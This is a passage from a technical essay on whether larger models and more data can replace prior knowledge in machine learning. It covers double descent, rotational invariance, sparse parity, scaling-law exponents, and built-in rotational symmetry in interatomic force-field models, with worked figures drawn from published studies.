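| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When variables are added in random order, the first ones increase the risk, because the estimation error each adds outweighs the little signal it brings. The risk then follows the double descent that Lavie and colleagues found with polynomials. The model beats one that always predicts zero only when it includes at least 73 variables, and it does best with all 100. So someone who fits by plain least squares without knowing which variables matter should use the largest model available.

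This advice depends on the noise. Belkin and colleagues show that the full model is best when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$. In this example, that threshold is about 1.7 and the actual ratio is 25. If the noise variance were above 0.59, the uninformed modeller would do best to include no variables.

The informed modeller does far better with far fewer parameters. The lowest risk is 0.119, with 14 variables, although anything from 12 to 15 is almost as good. Unpredictable noise accounts for 0.04 of this risk, so the avoidable error is about 0.08. The full model's avoidable error is 0.63, about eight times as large. Even a modeller who knows only the most important variable and ignores the other 99 gets a risk of 0.44, compared with 0.67 for all 100.

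Adding parameters does not close this gap, because the full model already contains every variable, but adding data would. By the same formula, the full model needs 152 examples to match the risk that the informed model reaches with 40. The weak form of the substitution claim therefore holds for this system, but it requires nearly four times the data. The full model's risk does not fall steadily as examples are added, because the peak moves with the number of examples. The risk is 0.41 with 80 examples, 0.54 with 90 and infinite with 100, so a modeller who stopped at 90 might conclude that more data was making the model worse. Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is always at least as good as the unpenalised fit in settings like this one, and Belkin and colleagues note that such a penalty removes the curve's double-descent shape.

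The example favours expertise in one respect. Importance falls steeply from one variable to the next, so knowing the order helps a lot. If all 100 variables had equal weights, there would be no order to know, and informed selection would give exactly the figures in the random column. Belkin and colleagues describe this kind of situation, where features are plentiful but individually too weak to choose between, and contrast it with "scientific" problems, where people carefully design or select the features. Whether prior knowledge can help much therefore depends on the system as well as the expert.

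### Why many methods are slow to discard irrelevant inputs

The regularised model in the simulation came much closer to the oracle than plain least squares did. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that in the worst case a large class of methods, including standard neural networks, lacks a similar ability to find the few inputs that matter.

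The proof concerns rotations of the inputs. With two variables, such as temperature and pressure (rescaled to comparable units), a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. This loses no information, but neither new variable is a temperature or a pressure. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Least squares and ridge regression have this property. So does a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every input, provided that its random starting weights favour no direction and that training uses ordinary gradient descent. This is because the first layer's weights rotate with the inputs, so each neuron's weighted sum stays the same (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024, *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse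 targets*). The Lasso is not rotationally invariant, because the sum of absolute weights changes under rotation.

Ng considers an apparently easy task. The label is 1 if the first of $d$ inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the other inputs are irrelevant. For every rotationally invariant method, there is a version of this task, with a particular input distribution, on which the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to $d/\epsilon$ to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$.

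A standard result guarantees that, among tasks where a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs decides the label, at least one requires a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon$. Rotating the inputs of that task until the weighted sum lines up with the first input produces a task in which only the first input matters. A rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions after the rotation as before, so it needs just as many examples.

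Such a method gets no benefit from the modeller's choice of variables. Modellers record temperature and pressure, rather than two arbitrary mixtures of them, because those quantities tend to matter individually, and the Lasso takes advantage of that choice. Ng also proved that for logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no labels) with the Lasso's penalty, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, its error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, while with a penalty on squared weights the error rate quickly approached 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

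The same reasoning shows how much of the full model's error in the 100-variable example comes from its training method. Warmuth and colleagues state the regression version of the result, which is that with one relevant variable out of $d$ and $k$ noise-free examples, any rotationally invariant method loses at least a share $1-k/d$ of the signal. For 40 examples and 100 variables the share is 0.6, exactly the lost signal in Belkin and colleagues' formula. The bound applies to their example too, because their normally distributed inputs have the same distribution in every direction. Adding the noise of 0.04 gives 0.64, so no rotationally invariant method could improve much on the full model's 0.67. A method that prefers a few large weights does not have this limit, and might do considerably better without being given the order.

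Ng's theorem is about the worst case, and the bound $1-k/d$ falls to zero once there are as many examples as inputs. With noise-free data, least squares then finds the right weights. Warmuth and colleagues showed that when the labels contain noise, rotationally invariant methods remain worse even with many more examples than inputs, by a factor of roughly $d/\log d$, or about 145 for a thousand inputs if one ignores constants. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to yes-or-no labels that occur with some probability. With $n$ examples, the excess error of a rotationally invariant method is then at least proportional to $(d-1)/n$, whereas the best achievable rate with $s$ relevant inputs is about $s\log(d/s)/n$. If the training data gave the probabilities instead of the outcomes, the same methods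 would recover the weights exactly once $n$ exceeds $d$, so more informative labels can partly replace knowledge of which inputs matter.

Warmuth and colleagues removed the invariance with a small change to the network: they replaced each first-layer weight $w_i$ with a product $u_iv_i$ and trained both factors. The network can still represent the same functions, but large weights now change faster than small ones, so training tends to build up a few weights and leave the rest near zero. They compared the two designs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, and both classified 85 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When they added as many pixels of pure noise as there were real ones, the modified network stayed at 85 per cent and the ordinary one dropped to 71. The extra first-layer parameters help here by changing the inductive bias.

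These results do not apply to all large networks. Convolution treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so a convolutional network is not rotationally invariant in this sense. Many developers also train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that breaks the invariance by adjusting the step size separately for each weight. This is not necessarily an improvement, since Warmuth and colleagues found that, on linear problems, such methods are biased against solutions with few nonzero weights and fit the noise before the signal.

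### What the linear case leaves out

The worked example assumes that the variables are independent, which is rarely true of raw data. In the film of the pendulum, thousands of pixels all depend on one angle. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which every variable is a noisy mixture of the same few hidden quantities. Each additional variable then provides another measurement of those quantities, which helps average out the noise. In this model, once there are more variables than examples, the error keeps falling as variables are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many, with no penalty on the weights. Assuming independent variables therefore understates the case for larger models when the inputs are pixels or other overlapping measurements.

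A linear model also needs a new measured variable for each added parameter, so part of the improvement from 80 variables to 100 in the example comes from new information. A network can grow while its inputs stay the same. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, separate the effect of more parameters from that of more information by studying a network with one hidden layer of neurons whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the weights from these neurons to the output, so the number of trained parameters equals the number of neurons, whatever the number of inputs. Double descent still appears, with a peak where there are as many neurons as examples, even when the data contain no noise. When the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the lowest error comes from networks with far more neurons than examples, so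 adding parameters can reduce error without adding information about the system.

Most important for the substitution claim, the linear case assumes that every relevant variable is already on the list, leaving only the choice of which to keep. No column of pixel values contains the pendulum's angle, and a linear model of the angle and angular velocity does not include $\sin\theta$ as a variable to select. The random neurons of Mei and Montanari combine inputs nonlinearly, but their combinations are fixed before training and unrelated to the task. A network that also trains its first layer can learn combinations that suit the system, and the formulas for linear models do not account for the benefit of doing so.

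## How networks find features nobody specified

Theorists often study how a network learns useful combinations of its inputs with a problem called sparse parity, in which no single input carries any information. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe it as a light bulb with $n$ switches, of which only $k$ work. Flipping any one of those $k$ always changes whether the bulb is lit, and the others do nothing. The training data are random settings of all the switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and nobody says which switches matter. If each switch $x_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and $S$ is the set of working switches, the label is

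$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

### Four working switches out of 51

If four of 51 switches work, there are $\binom{51}{4}=249{,}900$ candidates for $S$. In principle, very little data is enough to identify the right one. A wrong candidate matches the bulb only half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is about one in 4,000. In general, if $k$ of $n$ switches work, the number of examples needed grows only as $k\log n$.

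The hard part of finding the four working switches is the computation. Someone who knows the positions of three of them can't predict the bulb better than a coin toss, so a guess that identifies only some of the switches looks no better than one that identifies none. But in the linear case, each relevant variable improves the prediction on its own, so the Lasso can pick it out.

Gradient descent still finds a faint clue. Take a neuron whose 51 weights all start at 1 and whose activation function turns negative sums into zero. It is active only when more switches are at $+1$ than at $-1$. How training first changes weight $i$ depends on the average

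$$g_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[x_i\,y\,\mathbf{1}\big(\textstyle\sum_j x_j>0\big)\Big]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If switch $i$ works, then $x_iy$ is the product of the other three working switches, because $x_i$ cancels itself. If it does not work, $x_iy$ is a product of five switches. The majority of 51 switches is slightly correlated with the product of any three of them, and even less with the product of any five. The formulas that Edelman and colleagues use in their proofs put the size of $g_i$ at 0.00115 for a working switch and 0.00007 for any other, so training moves the four relevant weights about 16 times as far as the rest.

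The state of the bulb depends on how many of those four switches are at $+1$. Once a few neurons respond only to these switches, the output layer can easily reproduce that pattern by combining neurons with different thresholds.

Sampling noise easily hides a signal of 0.00115. An average over $m$ examples is typically off by about $0.7/\sqrt m$, so it takes about 380,000 examples for the error to shrink to the size of the signal.

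### Width as parallel search

Now suppose each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on nine randomly chosen switches and 0 on the others. About one neuron in 2,000 includes all four working switches. The majority of nine switches follows the product of three of them much more closely than the majority of 51 does, so the signal for such a neuron is about 0.02. The sampling error shrinks to that size after only 1,300 examples. Reliable detection takes more examples in either case, since some irrelevant weights will show large errors by chance. But a network with 10,000 of these neurons has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one that includes all four working switches, and the user doesn't have to know which one it is.

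Edelman and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer networks and even $k$. If each neuron starts with $s$ nonzero weights, a width proportional to $(n/s)^k$ and a number of examples proportional to $(s/k)^{k-1}n^2\log n$ are enough. When $s$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the width needn't grow with $n$, but the number of examples grows roughly as $n^{k+1}$. When $s$ is a constant, about $n^2\log n$ examples are enough, but the width has to grow as $n^k$.

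They also trained about 200,000 networks on parity problems, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and training sets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer training steps. Training took much longer when there was barely enough data, so longer training could partly make up for having fewer examples. In a preliminary test on 16 real tabular datasets, wider networks also tended to do better, and a few beat carefully tuned random forests (collections of decision trees, which usually do well on such data).

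### Where the exchange stops

The same work contains a lower bound on what training requires. Let $r$ be the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps, $m$ the number of examples and $\delta$ the probability of success. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and assuming some noise in the gradients, training can succeed on every possible set of switches only if

$$\frac{r\,T\,m}{\delta}>\frac12\binom nk$$

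Below this threshold, for at least one set of switches, the network usually trains exactly as if the labels contained no information. Extra size, time, data or luck can therefore make up for a shortage of one of the others.

The exchange has two limits. A network of any width still needs roughly $k\log n$ examples. When data are that scarce, the number of parameters times the number of steps must also be comparable to the number of candidates, so a larger network spreads out the search without reducing the total work. Going from four working switches to eight raises the minimum number of examples from about 18 to about 29, but the number of candidates from 249,900 to 637 million.

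Extra neurons also help only if they differ. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) distinguishes the size a network needs to compute an answer from the size it needs to discover one. Once someone knows which switches matter, a network with on the order of $k$ neurons can compute the parity, whatever $n$ is. Under simplifying assumptions, a network can discover the parity by training only if the number of examples times the number of effectively different neurons is about $n^{k-1}$, where neurons that respond in nearly the same way count as one. In small experiments with ten inputs, adding effectively different neurons kept shortening the time to fit the training data, but past a certain point no longer shortened the time to reach good test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer then fits the training examples so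 quickly that little error is left to train the first layer. Their analysis also implies that a network may need many neurons during training that it doesn't need for its final predictions.

Even partial knowledge greatly shortens the search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard networks of limited size need at least about $n^{k-1}$ steps to learn a parity of $k$ switches out of $n$ from a stream of fresh examples. Revealing one working switch turns a parity of three into a parity of two, which would cut the requirement from $n^2$ to $n$. With 51 switches, ignoring constants, it would fall from 2,601 steps to 51.

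### Many parameters, fixed features

It would be a mistake to conclude that parameters do the searching simply by being numerous. In a very wide network, training can fit the data by moving each weight only a tiny distance, because so many small changes add up. If $w_0$ are the starting weights and $w$ the final ones, the network's output is then approximately

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+(w-w_0)\cdot\nabla_wf(x;w_0)$$

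The gradients on the right depend on the input and the random starting weights, but not on anything the network learns. They are fixed features, and training only chooses a coefficient for each, as in linear regression. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime (a kernel measures how similar two inputs are according to fixed features). In the feature-learning or rich regime, training also changes the features. *Get rich quick* (2024) studies how each layer's starting scale and learning rate determine which regime a network enters. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore end up in different regimes.

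Extra width cannot make up for too little data when a lazy network learns sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues report that no method with a fixed kernel gets a low squared error unless the number of examples grows as $n^k$, however wide the network is and however long it trains. One explanation is that different parities are uncorrelated. A kernel method trained on $m$ examples can only combine $m$ functions, none of which depend on the labels. Averaged over all possible sets of switches, these functions capture at most a share $m/\binom nk$ of the signal. With 25,000 examples of the 51-switch problem, that limit is a tenth, even for an infinitely wide lazy network.

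Parity is close to a worst case for feature learning, though, and in many other problems the relevant features are much easier to detect from the data. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn a function that depends on its $d$ inputs only through a few weighted sums of them, using a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. No method could learn such a function from substantially fewer examples, and an earlier guarantee for standard networks required about $d^2$.

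In the proof, each early training step roughly multiplies a neuron's weights by the same matrix, which stretches them most along the relevant directions. The first layer must train long enough to reduce noise from the finite sample, but stop before every neuron turns toward the single strongest direction and the network loses the others. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and excludes some functions in which the network must find one feature before it can detect the next. It also doesn't cover the pendulum film, since the angle is not a weighted sum of pixels.

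Knowing more about the relevant features still reduces the amount of data a network needs. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) considers a single hidden weighted sum of only $k$ of the $d$ inputs. With a training procedure designed for that case, the number of examples needed depends on $k$ and hardly at all on $d$. As with the Lasso, the modeller has to assume that few inputs matter but doesn't have to know which ones.

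These results support the weak form of the substitution claim. A larger network can find features that nobody specified, provided training changes its internal features. The resources needed depend heavily on how visible the unspecified features are in the data.

### Why error falls as a power law

In most practical problems, error falls gradually as models grow, following the scaling law $E(N)\approx E_\infty+A\,N^{-\alpha_N}$. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the exponent $\alpha_N$ by the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent quantities needed to tell one example from another. Two frames of the pendulum film contain 98,304 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension is two, because the pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine all of those numbers.

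The theory assumes that the network has already reduced its inputs to $d$ such quantities. It then uses its parameters to divide the range of these quantities into small cells and fits a simple function in each. If the range is a $d$-dimensional cube and each cell has side $s$, there are $s^{-d}$ cells, and the number of parameters $N$ is proportional to that. For a smooth function and a linear fit within each cell, the error is proportional to $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$. Since $s$ is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$,

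$$E(N)-E_\infty\;\propto\;N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the part of the error above the floor therefore takes $2^{d/4}$ times as many parameters. This is a factor of 1.4 for two dimensions, 32 for twenty and about 5,800 for fifty. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to data. The typical distance from a new case to the nearest of $P$ training examples shrinks as $P^{-1/d}$, which gives the same exponent for data as for parameters.

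The formula does not include the number of raw inputs. If the theory is right, a network that starts from pixels can improve at the same rate as one that receives the angle and the angular velocity, provided training finds a two-dimensional description. Prior knowledge would change the exponent only by lowering $d$. For example, an engineer who supplies the Reynolds number instead of density, speed, viscosity and diameter reduces four dimensions to one, which raises the predicted exponent from 1 to 4. But a network given the four separate quantities might discover the combination itself. Sharma and Kaplan treat $4/d$ as a lower limit, which the exponent can exceed when the function has a special structure.

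The formula fit the results well in experiments where one network learned to imitate another, which let Sharma and Kaplan control the dimension of the data. The evidence from real data is weaker. Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear for standard image collections. For language models of the GPT type, the exponent for parameters was about 0.076, which under the formula corresponds to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is consistent with the formula as a lower limit on the exponent but hardly confirms it.

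Newer work suggests that dimension is only part of the explanation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a language model's error falls with more training text, using only two measurements of the text itself. The first is how correlations between tokens (words or pieces of words) weaken with the distance $n$ between them, which follows $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how uncertainty about the next token, above its floor, falls with the length $n$ of the preceding context, which follows $n^{-\gamma}$. The noise in an estimated correlation is proportional to $1/\sqrt P$, where $P$ is the number of training tokens, so the longest distance at which a correlation stands out grows as $P^{1/2\beta}$. If a model can use context up to that distance, its error above the floor is proportional to $P^{-\gamma/2\beta}$.

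This gives exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and both agree well with the trained models. The test covers useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of commercial models. Power laws in the data may not be necessary. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on random walks through random graphs, and the error fell as a power law even though these data contain none.

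### A constant factor or a different exponent

Prior knowledge can improve a scaling law by lowering the constant $A$ or by raising the exponent, and how much a model loses without that knowledge depends on which one changes. Suppose that the error of an informed model, above its floor, is $E=C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is computation in arbitrary units. If a model built without the same knowledge follows $E=3\,C^{-1/2}$, the missing knowledge triples the error. If it instead follows $E=C^{-1/4}$, the missing knowledge halves the exponent.

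| Error wanted | Computation, informed model | Computation, error tripled | Computation, exponent halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 9 million | 1 trillion |

Under the first law, a model without prior knowledge of the relevant features needs nine times as much computation as an informed one to reach any given level of accuracy. If computation becomes nine times cheaper, the uninformed model will cost what the informed one used to. Under the second law, the multiple rises from 100 to a million as the desired accuracy increases, so no fixed multiple is enough for every level of accuracy.

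A difference in the constant factor alone can still greatly increase the computation needed. If both models have exponent $\alpha$ and their constants are $A_U$ without the prior knowledge and $A_K$ with it, the model without it needs $(A_U/A_K)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much computation to match the other. With an exponent of 0.1, a constant twice as large requires 1,024 times as much computation.

The linear example with ten relevant variables among a thousand is of the first kind. The error of least squares falls as $1/\sqrt n$ whether or not the relevant variables have been selected, but without the selection it takes about a hundred times as many examples to reach any given accuracy. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. It shows that convolutional networks improve faster with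 scale than transformers do on artificial languages with nested structure, because their local connections and shared weights match how the data are generated. For natural language, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues think it possible that many deep architectures share an exponent and differ only in their constants, while kernel methods and shallow networks have much worse exponents.

Learning features can change the scaling exponent. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a simplified network in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. In the lazy regime, its error falls with training time $t$ as $t^{-b}$, where $b$ is small if the starting features suit the task badly. For $b<1$, feature learning changes this to $t^{-2b/(1+b)}$. An exponent of 0.25 becomes 0.4, and very small exponents nearly double. For easier tasks, with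 $b>1$, feature learning lowers the error only by a constant factor. It never changes the exponent for the number of parameters. The predictions matched networks trained on images of handwritten digits, but networks trained on small colour photographs eventually improved faster than predicted.

In practice, a larger constant can be hard to distinguish from a smaller exponent. When both axes are logarithmic, a larger constant shifts a straight line and a smaller exponent changes its slope, but the error floor also bends the line. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out of the fit can understate an exponent by a factor of more than two. Comparing the exponents measured for molecular models with and without built-in symmetry therefore requires checking how wide a range of sizes the fits cover and whether they include a floor.

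## Whether built-in symmetry still helps at scale

Researchers have most carefully measured the disadvantage of omitting prior knowledge in models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Modellers know that rotating a molecule does not change its energy. They can build this symmetry into the architecture or let the model learn it during training, and several teams have compared the two choices across wide ranges of model size, data and computation.

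### Energies, forces and rotations

Chemists need forces to run simulations. From the force on every atom, a program works out where the atoms will be about a femtosecond later, and it repeats this step many thousands of times to follow a liquid or a protein. Density functional theory, the usual approximation to quantum mechanics, supplies accurate forces, but its cost typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on such calculations to give nearly the same answers far faster. It takes the position $x_i$ and chemical element of each atom and predicts the total energy $E$ and the forces

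$$F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}$$

Each force points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest. For any rotation $R$ of the whole molecule, the true energy and forces satisfy

$$E(Rx)=E(x),\qquad F_i(Rx)=R\,F_i(x)$$

When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant architecture satisfies both conditions for every setting of its parameters, including the random one before training.

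Most of these networks work by passing messages. The network keeps a list of numbers for each atom, and each layer updates that list with a message from every neighbour within a few ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). In an unconstrained network, the message can depend in any way on $r_{uv}$, the arrow between atoms $u$ and $v$, so a neighbour to the left can have a different effect from a neighbour above. An equivariant network restricts how the arrow enters. A very simple one would compute the force on atom $v$ as

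$$F_v=\sum_u c\big(\|r_{uv}\|\big)\,r_{uv}$$

where the learned function $c$ returns a single number. Rotating the molecule leaves every distance, and so every value of $c$, unchanged. It turns every arrow by $R$, so the sum turns by $R$ too. Training can give $c$ any shape without breaking the symmetry.

This formula is too simple for real molecules, because the force between two atoms also depends on where the others are. Practical architectures therefore use more geometric information. GemNet-OC computes messages from distances, bond angles and the twist angles defined by four atoms. EGNN passes several vectors per atom from layer to layer. eSEN uses spherical harmonics, standard functions that describe how a quantity varies with direction, with higher orders capturing finer detail. This added geometry makes the networks more complicated and often slower on ordinary hardware, which is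 the main practical argument for dropping the symmetry constraint.

### Colliding objects: a constant factor

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared the two choices on a different physical problem. In their simulated scenes, three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where they will be at the next. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way.

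They trained a standard transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network that follows the same design closely. Even the standard transformer had some prior knowledge built in. Its output did not depend on the order in which the surface triangles were listed, and it moved each object as a rigid whole. With practically unlimited data and a budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the best losses followed

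$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The two exponents agree within their uncertainty, so the equivariant network's advantage here is a constant factor. Its loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. By these formulas, the standard transformer needs about 16 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with $10^{17}$ operations. The fitted curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, but given the uncertainty in the exponents, they could also stay parallel.

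These figures are theoretical counts of operations. Two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. A 16-fold reduction in operations might therefore shorten training by much less until someone writes faster code.

The equivariant network's lead grew when data were scarce, but data augmentation (here, randomly rotating, shifting or reflecting each training scene every time it is used) let the standard transformer catch up after thousands of passes over a small dataset. This is good evidence that the symmetry need not be built into the architecture, but weaker evidence that larger models can replace prior knowledge, because anyone who augments the data with rotations already knows that rotations are a symmetry.

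### Molecules: a different exponent

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect on molecules. They trained four architectures on 34 million examples of electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations, and used each example once. The loss combines the errors in energy and force. For each architecture, they fitted $L=F\,C^{-\gamma}$ to the best loss $L$ at each compute budget $C$, measured in units of $10^{15}$ operations.

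| Architecture | Geometry in the messages | Constant $F$ | Exponent $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw arrows | 0.928 | 0.142 |
| EGNN (extended) | lengths of several arrows per atom | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | distances, bond angles, twist angles | 0.488 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | spherical harmonics | 0.703 | 0.403 |

Solving $L=F\,C^{-\gamma}$ for $C$ gives the computation that the first and last architectures need to reach a given loss. Because their exponents differ, the gap between them widens as the loss falls.

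| Loss wanted | Unconstrained | eSEN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 375 | 4.1 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 2,840 (extrapolated) | 8.3 | 340 |
| 0.2 | 49,400 (extrapolated) | 22.6 | 2,200 |

The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters. Training it on all the data took about 436 of these units, which corresponds to a loss of 0.39 on the fitted curve, so only the ratio of 92 is within the tested range. The ratio of 2,200 relies on the curve continuing unchanged to more than a hundred times that much computation, and on more data being available. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh estimate that, with this dataset, the unconstrained network's loss would stay above about 0.22 however many parameters it had.

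The fits meet the requirements for comparing exponents. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh allowed for an error floor, it was close to zero for all four architectures, so neglecting it does not explain the difference. The unconstrained networks covered a wide range of sizes, from 0.2 to 79 million parameters. The equivariant networks also improved faster when compared by hours of training on identical hardware, so slow code does not cancel their advantage here. Within a single design, eSEN, raising the highest order of spherical harmonics from two to four also improved the exponent.

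They also tried three ways to help the unconstrained network without changing its architecture:

- They added a penalty to the training objective for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This made training six times as expensive and left the exponent for computation unchanged.
- They averaged the predictions over up to 32 rotations of the molecule at test time, which lowered the error slightly.
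- They trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, with and without random rotations. Without them, the network eventually overfitted. With them, it returned to its old scaling law, with an exponent of about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

Brehmer and colleagues found that random rotations can replace fresh data. But in the last result, for molecules, adding random rotations did not raise the unconstrained network's rate of improvement to that of the equivariant network.

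Nobody has a good explanation for such a large change in the exponent. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, symmetry should help by reducing the number of independent quantities, $d$, needed to describe an example. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotations account for only three of them. Removing those three would raise the predicted exponent for parameters, $4/d$, from 0.044 to 0.046, or about 3 per cent. The measured exponent rises from 0.28 for the unconstrained network to 0.82 for eSEN.

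Symmetry may be only part of the difference between these architectures. The unconstrained network got worse as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added layers, so they used five layers for it and twelve for eSEN. GemNet-OC used neighbours up to 10 ångströms away, while the others stopped at 6. It also scaled better than EGNN, although both respect rotations exactly, which suggests that the amount of geometric detail in the messages matters too. A better unconstrained design might have a steeper scaling curve.

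### Geometric features that stop helping

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) built such a design, called AllScAIP, in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each layer has two attention steps, in which the network computes how strongly each item should influence the others. The first combines information among neighbouring atoms, and the second connects every atom in the molecule to every other. The architecture does not enforce rotational symmetry.

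To find out which prior knowledge remains useful at scale, they added two optional geometric encodings, one for the angles between neighbours and one for the distances between atoms. They trained networks of two sizes on two amounts of data, with and without both encodings. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, and force errors are in meV per ångström.

| Parameters | Training examples | Energy error with / without | Force error with / without |
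|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 1.46 / 1.75 | 9.35 / 10.21 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 1.16 / 1.25 | 6.88 / 7.55 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 0.85 / 0.98 | 6.61 / 7.22 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 0.67 / 0.64 | 5.10 / 5.23 |

In the smallest setting, the encodings cut the energy error by a sixth. In the largest, the network without them has a slightly lower energy error and a slightly higher force error. (A bug in the shared software made the per-atom energy errors look too high for all models, but the errors in total energy, which Qu and colleagues also give, have the same pattern.)

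The result in the largest setting is better described as a tie than as a win for the plainer network. Removing only the angles there raises the energy error to 0.73, and removing only the distances raises it to 0.72, yet removing both lowers it to 0.64. This pattern probably reflects chance variation between training runs or an awkward interaction between the encodings. The amount of training also changed along with the amount of data. Eighty passes over 4 million molecules process 320 million examples in total, while ten passes over 102 million process about a billion.

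Equal performance is enough to favour the plainer network because it runs faster. With 85 million parameters, it simulated a thousand-atom system about 3.6 times as fast as the version with both encodings. This supports the claim that scale can be a more economical choice than building in these two features, at least once the larger training run has been paid for.

The attention step that connects all atoms remained useful at every scale tested. Without it, and with no encodings, the energy error in the largest setting rose from 0.64 to 0.96. The effect was greatest for biomolecules, which are the largest systems in the collection and have distant charges that affect one another. The step mainly removes the assumption that only nearby atoms matter. It could be called prior knowledge, since chemists know that long-range forces exist, but it doesn't specify the form of those forces.

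Qu and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned rotational symmetry. They rotated a thousand test structures and compared the forces the network predicted for the rotated structures with its original predictions, rotated the same way. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the directions match exactly, was 0.68 before training and 0.9999 after. UMA, an equivariant model, also scored 0.9999.

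### What training can find, and what modellers still build in

Rotations are an unusually easy symmetry to learn. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many rotated copies of a structure training would need. They assume that energies change noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can rotate to any point on a sphere with an area of $4\pi\cdot4^2\approx201$ square ångströms. Covering that sphere with patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångströms takes about 20,000 copies, which is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

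The same count rules out learning other symmetries from examples. The energy does not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed, but 30 neighbours have $30!\approx2.7\times10^{32}$ possible orders. It also doesn't depend on where the molecule is, and the number of possible shifts is unlimited. Nearly all current architectures therefore build in both symmetries, including those their developers call unconstrained. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer that received raw coordinates and no built-in information about which atoms were neighbours, and its learning curves flattened almost at once.

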